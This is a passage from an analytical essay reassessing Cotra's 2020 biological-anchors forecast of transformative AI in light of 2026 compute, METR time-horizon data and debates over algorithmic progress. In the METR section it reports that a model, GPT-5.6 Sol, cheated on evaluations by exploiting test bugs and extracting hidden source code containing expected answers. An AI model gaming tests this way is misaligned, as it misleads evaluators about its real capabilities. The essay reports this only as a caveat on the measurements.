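| Training FLOP (short horizon for Cotra) | 10^31 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 million times |

Cotra assumed that a network does 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs. DeepSeek-V3 does two per active parameter, or 0.11 if all its parameters are counted, so it is unclear which count belongs in her formula. DeepSeek trained it on 400 tokens per active parameter, or 22 per total parameter, which is close to DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That may well be a coincidence, since several developers were then using about 15 trillion tokens regardless of the size of their networks. The choice of count also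 affects estimates of training computation, because a conventional network with all 671 billion parameters active would have needed 18 times as much to train on the same text.

The leading American models are larger, but their developers keep the details secret. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI could get more from reinforcement learning at that point than from another increase in pretraining. If the largest runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year since Grok 4, they would now use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

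Spending gives a rough check on that number. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the whole sum would buy about 10^28 FLOP, and much of it went to serving customers and running experiments. So no training run has come within a factor of 1,000 of 10^31 FLOP.

That comparison is in physical FLOP, but Cotra's 10^31 figure assumes 2020 algorithms. At her own rate of algorithmic progress, the requirement would have fallen to between 1 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP by now. At the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI later estimated, it would be about 10^28 FLOP, two or three times the compute of the largest run. The gap between the largest run and her short-horizon anchor therefore depends almost entirely on which rate is right.

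### What these models can do

Models far smaller than the brain-sized network in Cotra's forecast already do work that she expected to require a network close to that size. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

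Current models are not yet transformative AI as Cotra defined it, because economic growth is nowhere near ten times its earlier rate. They also aren't all-round substitutes for staff. Epoch AI tried six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A forecaster can't conclude from these models that a network of 10^11 or 10^12 parameters is enough for transformative AI, but they do make it harder to insist that 3 × 10^14 are needed.

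### METR's task time horizon

The most widely used measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, the evaluation group whose data the AI Futures Project extrapolates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, which ranged from one second to 30 hours. They ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted the curve

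probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's task time horizon is h, the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

| Model | Year | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
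| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months. The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

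Cotra, who now works at METR, was among those who underestimated progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours.

She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old task set had few long tasks, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated when METR (2026) tested it. The model exploited bugs in the tests so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts. In one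 task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

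### Why a long task horizon says little about training

Cotra's H is the amount of experience a model needs per learning signal during training, while METR's task time horizon describes which tasks the finished model can do. The two quantities have similar names and both come in units of time, but neither can be calculated from the other, so a 12-hour time horizon is not a measurement of H.

METR measures a task's length by the time a person would take to do it. AI agents are usually several times faster, partly because they can write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a model a few thousand tokens, or several subjective minutes at human reading speed.

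A model can get better at long tasks just by getting better at short steps. If it makes a fatal mistake on each step with probability e, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls to 50% at about n = 0.69/e. That is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 690 at 0.1%. Frequent feedback that cuts the error rate tenfold would therefore make the task time horizon ten times longer, even if training included no long tasks.

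Real models roughly fit this picture. On the simple assumption, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth, which makes sense if some tasks are harder than others for reasons besides length. Their comparison of failures also fits. Of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Noticing that an action has failed is a skill a model can practise in minutes.

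### Whether long tasks needed long training

Published experiments have mostly found that training agents works better when it starts with short episodes. Zhang and colleagues review several of them. In one, reinforcement learning with a large allowance of actions from the outset "quickly collapses", because the untrained agent fills the extra steps with redundant reasoning and pointless actions. In another, web-browsing agents trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps did worse than agents with a shorter limit. Gradually lengthening the episodes worked better in both. These episodes still lasted only tens of actions, far short of the subjective months or years in Cotra's long-horizon anchor, and academic groups ran the experiments on fairly small models.

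The evidence about training at the leading companies is indirect. If models could only do tasks as long as the ones they had trained on, a model that could do tasks that take a person a working week would imply that its developer had built huge numbers of week-long training tasks. That seems unlikely but isn't impossible, since a fast agent may finish a week of human work in a few hours. We can be fairly confident that nobody has trained a model on billions of year-long samples, because there isn't enough computing power to do it.

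The weaknesses of current models are perhaps the best evidence that something is still missing. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

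The long-horizon theory could explain why models fell short at designing evaluations and choosing research directions, because it takes months to learn whether either was a good idea and training can't easily supply that signal. But models also fell short at judging philosophical arguments, which takes only minutes. The obstacle there is that nobody can check the answer automatically, at any speed. Cotra's formula has a term for slow feedback but none for missing or untrustworthy feedback, which may be the larger problem. Models have still made progress. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

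### Learning new skills

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Her test case was an unfamiliar video game, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is now very close to that. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In OpenAI's announcement of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called that model a step change in how efficiently it learns to handle new environments.

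Cotra had estimated that training a model with this ability would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming a horizon of one subjective hour. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably about 200 times bigger. The result is therefore consistent with her estimate but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI also hasn't published how it trained Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the training included hour-long episodes.

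Learning a game in one sitting is also easier than learning a job. A model that works out the rules of an environment keeps them in its notes or its current input, without changing its parameters. Much real work depends on knowledge built up over months. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors, who lacked that knowledge, took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and that AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would suggest.

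The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap in data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, models handled staff tasks that took a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap comes from comparing insiders' times with newcomers' times, as in the contractor experiment, and some from messier tasks. Naam also found the gap widening, as OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, practice on short, checkable tasks is improving models faster at such tasks than at the work their developers need done.

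## Which assumption made the 2020 dates late: the debate of 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander asks why the dates in Cotra's report now look too late. He credits her with predicting the AI boom and the steady returns to extra computation, and blames most of a twenty-year error on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the measured rate at about 200%. He thinks her choice of anchors made little difference. His readers disputed much of this, including whether anyone could yet call the forecast late.

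### What the forecast is late compared with

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check Cotra's median against the actual date. Alexander instead compares it with newer forecasts, most of which he places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. One reader asked why he counted Davidson's forecast of 2043 as a failure but treated Epoch AI's forecast for the 2040s as still open. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson had both relied on an estimate of algorithmic progress now known to be wrong, and that Cotra had changed her mind. He agreed that the distinction was a judgement call.

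The newer forecasts also disagree with one another. Sarma and colleagues collect several, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds another, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and compute-based models | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
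| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |

(The 2026 panel's dates assume that the event happens this century.)

Different definitions explain much of the spread in forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation of labour 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task, partly because automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Cotra forecast a tenfold rise in economic growth, which is probably harder to achieve than AGI under most definitions.

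Her median is not late compared with the 2026 panel's, but it is ten to twenty years later than the prediction markets' dates, though those mostly concern an easier event. The direction of change is clearer than the dates. The researchers' median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

Cotra's view has also changed. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, she said in a New York Times discussion in early 2026 that AGI was very likely within ten years, but she expected only limited effects by 2030. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with her 2022 median of 2040 and her later admission that she had underestimated recent progress.

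### How fast effective compute was supposed to grow

Alexander's argument depends on a table of yearly growth rates. According to Epoch AI's measurements, physical computation in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved about threefold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth, but this is probably a slip, since he gives the same figure for the observed growth in physical computation.

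Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give a lower number, roughly 2.5. She assumes that each year spending grows by a factor of 1.41, computation per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by about the same. The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model also gives 2.5 for his original settings, so the comparison should be between 2.5 and 10.7, which makes the error larger than Alexander says.

That comparison is unfair to Cotra for the years before 2025. She expected spending to jump to $1 billion by 2025, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that year, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run grew between four- and fivefold a year from GPT-3, as her forecast implied. Alexander says in the comments that she got the size of the top model of 2025 almost exactly right. Up to that point, then, her error was almost entirely about what developers could do with a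 given amount of computation.

Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But the rerun he cites also cut the training requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude. With only the new growth rates, the model gave late 2034.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020). They measured how much computation six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or improved by 68% a year. They also cited a similar trend in software for a type of planning problem, where the time to solve a standard set of problems on the same hardware had halved every 13 months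 for 21 years.

Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which she did not examine in detail. Christiano, who knew its results, thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. She doubted that researchers would work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, and she thought such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed this compute would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and expected many readers to choose differently.

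According to Alexander, later research found that the rate varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's level of performance, whereas frontier AI still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra could have seen signs of this in 2020. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the review, pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also reported halving times of between 25 days and six months for other tasks. Most of these tasks were harder, and most of the networks were transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models.

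For the median of the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's rate of improvement gives a date in the mid-2040s, the rate for image classifiers gives about 2039, and a threefold improvement every year gives about 2032. So Cotra's downward adjustment made the date about five years later, and relying on image classifiers added about seven more.

Both earlier dates omit her cap on total algorithmic progress, which was three orders of magnitude for this anchor. Algorithms reach the cap in about 2040 at her rate, but in 2026 if they improve threefold a year. After that, only cheaper chips and higher spending can close the gap, so developers still have to wait until the 2040s. Alexander thinks correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have been enough to bring the forecast very close to current ones, but this is true only if the cap is also removed.

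### Converting orders of magnitude into years

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, an error in the training requirement moves the date by

years = log₁₀(error) / log₁₀(g)

where the error is a multiple, such as 1,000. Neighbouring horizon bands in Cotra's model are about three orders of magnitude apart, and the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven apart.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | One order of magnitude | Three | Seven |
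|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra after 2025) | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 18 years |
| 4.7-fold (measured growth in computation, Cotra's algorithms) | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's measurements) | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |

Alexander argues that the choice of horizon makes little difference on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rate of growth, however, switching from the short horizon to the long one delays the forecast by 18 years, nearly as much as the error he is trying to explain, and by about three decades once her limit on spending takes effect. The horizon matters much less if growth is 10.7-fold a year, but only because fast growth shrinks the effect of every error in the requirement.

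His other reason is that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the median. This is true with Cotra's weights, but it would not have reassured anyone who had to choose a single anchor. In 2021, Kokotajlo had already got a median of 2031 by putting all the weight on the short horizon and changing some other inputs.

Alexander also thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. But METR measures how long tasks take people, not the interval between learning signals in training. That interval is still very short on average for current models, so their success at long tasks is no evidence against the short-horizon anchor.

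An error in the rate of algorithmic progress takes time to build up. The difference between 30% and 200% a year is about 0.36 of an order of magnitude per year, or a factor of roughly 140 by the end of 2026. It takes ten years to match the gap between the short-horizon and medium-horizon medians, and twenty to match the gap between short and long. In 2020, getting the horizon right therefore mattered more for forecasting the next few years, while the rate mattered more for forecasting 2050.

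Growth of 10.7-fold a year can't continue for long either. If spending on the largest run rose 2.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach Cotra's limit, 1% of the largest economy's GDP, in about 2031. After that, correcting a training requirement that was a thousand times too low would again delay the date by much more than three years.

### What the measured gains consist of

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress is an assumption about how quickly people will replace the training methods of 2020 with ones that need less computation. It does not specify the new methods. Whether a single yearly rate can describe this progress depends on where the gains come from.

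Epoch AI's estimate for language models, based on hundreds of published systems, implies that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind this number. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from the transformer design itself, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9.

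The team found much larger gains from two changes that help more as scale increases. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a reduction in computation of about 350-fold. The other change was DeepMind's 2022 correction to the ratio of data to parameters, which they estimate reduced computation 3.7-fold at that scale. Together, these changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, counted in orders of magnitude.

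That is a long extrapolation, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The reconstruction also reaches only 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000. But if the pattern is even roughly right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which earlier algorithm is used for comparison. If developers switch to transformers once and afterwards only build larger ones, their algorithms seem to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens as models grow, even though they have not improved at all relative to the first transformer.

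This is a serious problem for Alexander's explanation. Cotra started from the algorithms of 2020, when GPT-3 was already a transformer, so her training requirement included whatever advantage transformers have at large scale. To correct her forecast, Alexander needs the rate of improvement over 2020 transformers, and a rate measured partly against LSTMs may be much too high.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a figure close to Cotra's. It estimates that, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The author claims no expertise in training language models and draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation.

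The post counts other kinds of progress separately. Engineers keep adapting their programs to new chips, but mostly to keep a growing share of the hardware from sitting idle. Developers pay experts to write training data and use large models to generate it for small ones. They have also found ways to handle longer inputs, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning on reasoning, whose value is hard to express as a saving in computation.

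The post tests its account on nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. This 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The last three factors are guesses. If they are about right, algorithms and data together reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 70% a year. That is close to the rate for image classifiers, which Cotra decided was too fast.

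If Cotra's dates are late and the slower estimates of algorithmic progress are right, most of the error is in her training requirement. The largest training run of late 2026 uses around 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have improved by 30% a year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is near the median of the lifetime anchor. Today's models would then be doing a working week's worth of programming with hundreds of times less computation than the short-horizon anchor requires for transformative AI. If algorithms have instead improved threefold a year, the run is equivalent to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the short-horizon median, and today's models are roughly as capable as someone who believed in short horizons might have expected. The forecast date depends only on the requirement divided by the gain from better algorithms, so we can't tell from the date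 alone which of the two Cotra got wrong.

### Whether algorithms would keep improving without more computation

Cotra gave algorithmic progress and computation separate trends, but progress in algorithms may depend on computation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that some methods pay off only at large scale. Another is that researchers need computation to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* represents this with an equation that economists use for research in general:

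dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the multiplier from better algorithms, E is the computation spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if E keeps growing, and the steady rate is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of E halves, then so, eventually, does the rate of algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's projections for its own computing budget, the paper's model puts AI that reliably completes month-long tasks seven years later than the current trend would. (Reliably here means 80% of the time.)

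Progress also depends on labour, which AI may increasingly supply. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human work. In preliminary runs, METR spent more than $10,000 on AI agents working on the same problem and scored their performance, in dollars, at between $0 and $3,000. METR considers it credible that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but finds it hard to tell by how much. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's 30% with a constant 200% therefore still assumes a fixed rate, although progress could slow down as spending levels off or speed up as AI does more of the research.

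### Reasoning models as the missing method

Yudkowsky thought Alexander had overlooked the largest error. Alexander wrote in his review that methods had not changed in the way Yudkowsky had predicted, and he treated the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as too small a change to explain much. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that run-time computation and reinforcement learning on reasoning were exactly what he had meant by algorithms that use computation in a different way. He and Christiano had discussed the idea in the 2010s, and he had left it out of his 2021 essay partly to avoid drawing attention to it.

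That makes it impossible to score as a public prediction. But Yudkowsky could point to a line in the essay saying that even a small change within deep learning would upset the calculation if it cut the computation needed by more than half every two years. Alexander accepted that he had misread how large a change Yudkowsky meant, and edited the review. By Yudkowsky's standard, they disagree less than it seems. Algorithms that improve by 200% a year halve the computation needed every seven or eight months, so if Alexander's figure is right, ordinary progress had already upset the calculation.

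Another critic of the review argued that run-time computation explains a large part of the recent speed-up. Each earlier numbered GPT model used about a hundred times as much training computation as its predecessor, but GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still a clear advance. One respondent agreed that reasoning had produced about two years of progress at almost no cost, but argued that this did not change the long-term trend, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, while developers can still increase pretraining by several orders of magnitude.

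The timing also suggests that reasoning models are not the main explanation for the gap in Alexander's table. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress comes from models built before 2024, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by two years before o1 appeared. Reasoning models may well explain why many forecasts moved earlier again after o1.

### An adjustment with no date attached

Schneider-Joseph's main criticism concerned the brain, and Alexander found it interesting enough to repeat in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, where he asked whether everyone had missed it. Cotra had allowed for human designs being 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than nature's, plus or minus one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in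 2020, and would have yielded much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040.

The model needs a figure for 2020 because it applies algorithmic progress from that year onwards. If the comparisons with the brain fit another year equally well, the starting point is uncertain by however much algorithms improve between the two years. Over twenty years, that is a factor of 100 to 1,000 with Cotra's halving times of two to three years, but more than a billion if algorithms improve threefold a year. Correcting the rate therefore weakens this part of the estimate, because an undated comparison is less informative when algorithms improve faster.

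Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared the abilities of AI systems to those of animals with similar numbers of neurons, and that this should partly avoid the problem. Those comparisons do use AI systems from a known year, but they are very rough, because people have to judge without a measurement whether a program is as impressive as a bee.

### Whether a better input would have changed the answer

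The critic who stressed run-time computation also rejected Alexander's view that the method had worked apart from one bad number. Rough estimates often succeed because their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. The errors cancel this way only when every guess is roughly right. Averaging several anchors helps if they are noisy measurements of the same thing, but not if the way they were produced is unrelated to the answer.

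For this critic, the evolution anchor was a warning sign. Most of its computation comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems probably had little to do with how human intelligence evolved. The critic compared it to an economist's growth forecast that gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. The extremes might cancel, but a prime minister would stop trusting the other 80%. (The critic admitted that the comparison was hyperbolic.)

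The objection is a good reason to ignore the evolution anchor, but a weaker reason to ignore the others. Cotra's forecast of the largest training run was accurate, and the short-horizon anchor plausibly has some connection to reality, since training with very frequent feedback has produced models that do a great deal of skilled work. A commenter who agreed with the critic gave a practical example from 2015, when they were asked to forecast the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years ahead. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter published a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number.

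Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's median. He suspected that social pressure had more or less settled her answer, and that she would have offset a faster rate by adjusting some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. He didn't accuse her of doing this deliberately. His evidence was that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. He acknowledged that the update came before ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more.

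Alexander answered that Cotra had little room to adjust this input because she had only one real study to work from. He added that even the study's unadjusted rate would have given a date much too late. This second point is doubtful, because for the medium-horizon anchor the unadjusted rate gives about 2039 without the cap, which is within the range of current forecasts. Ngo replied that Cotra's update had brought the median forward by ten years through several changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She had lowered the bar for transformative AI and given more weight to short training horizons, and she could have made both changes in 2020.
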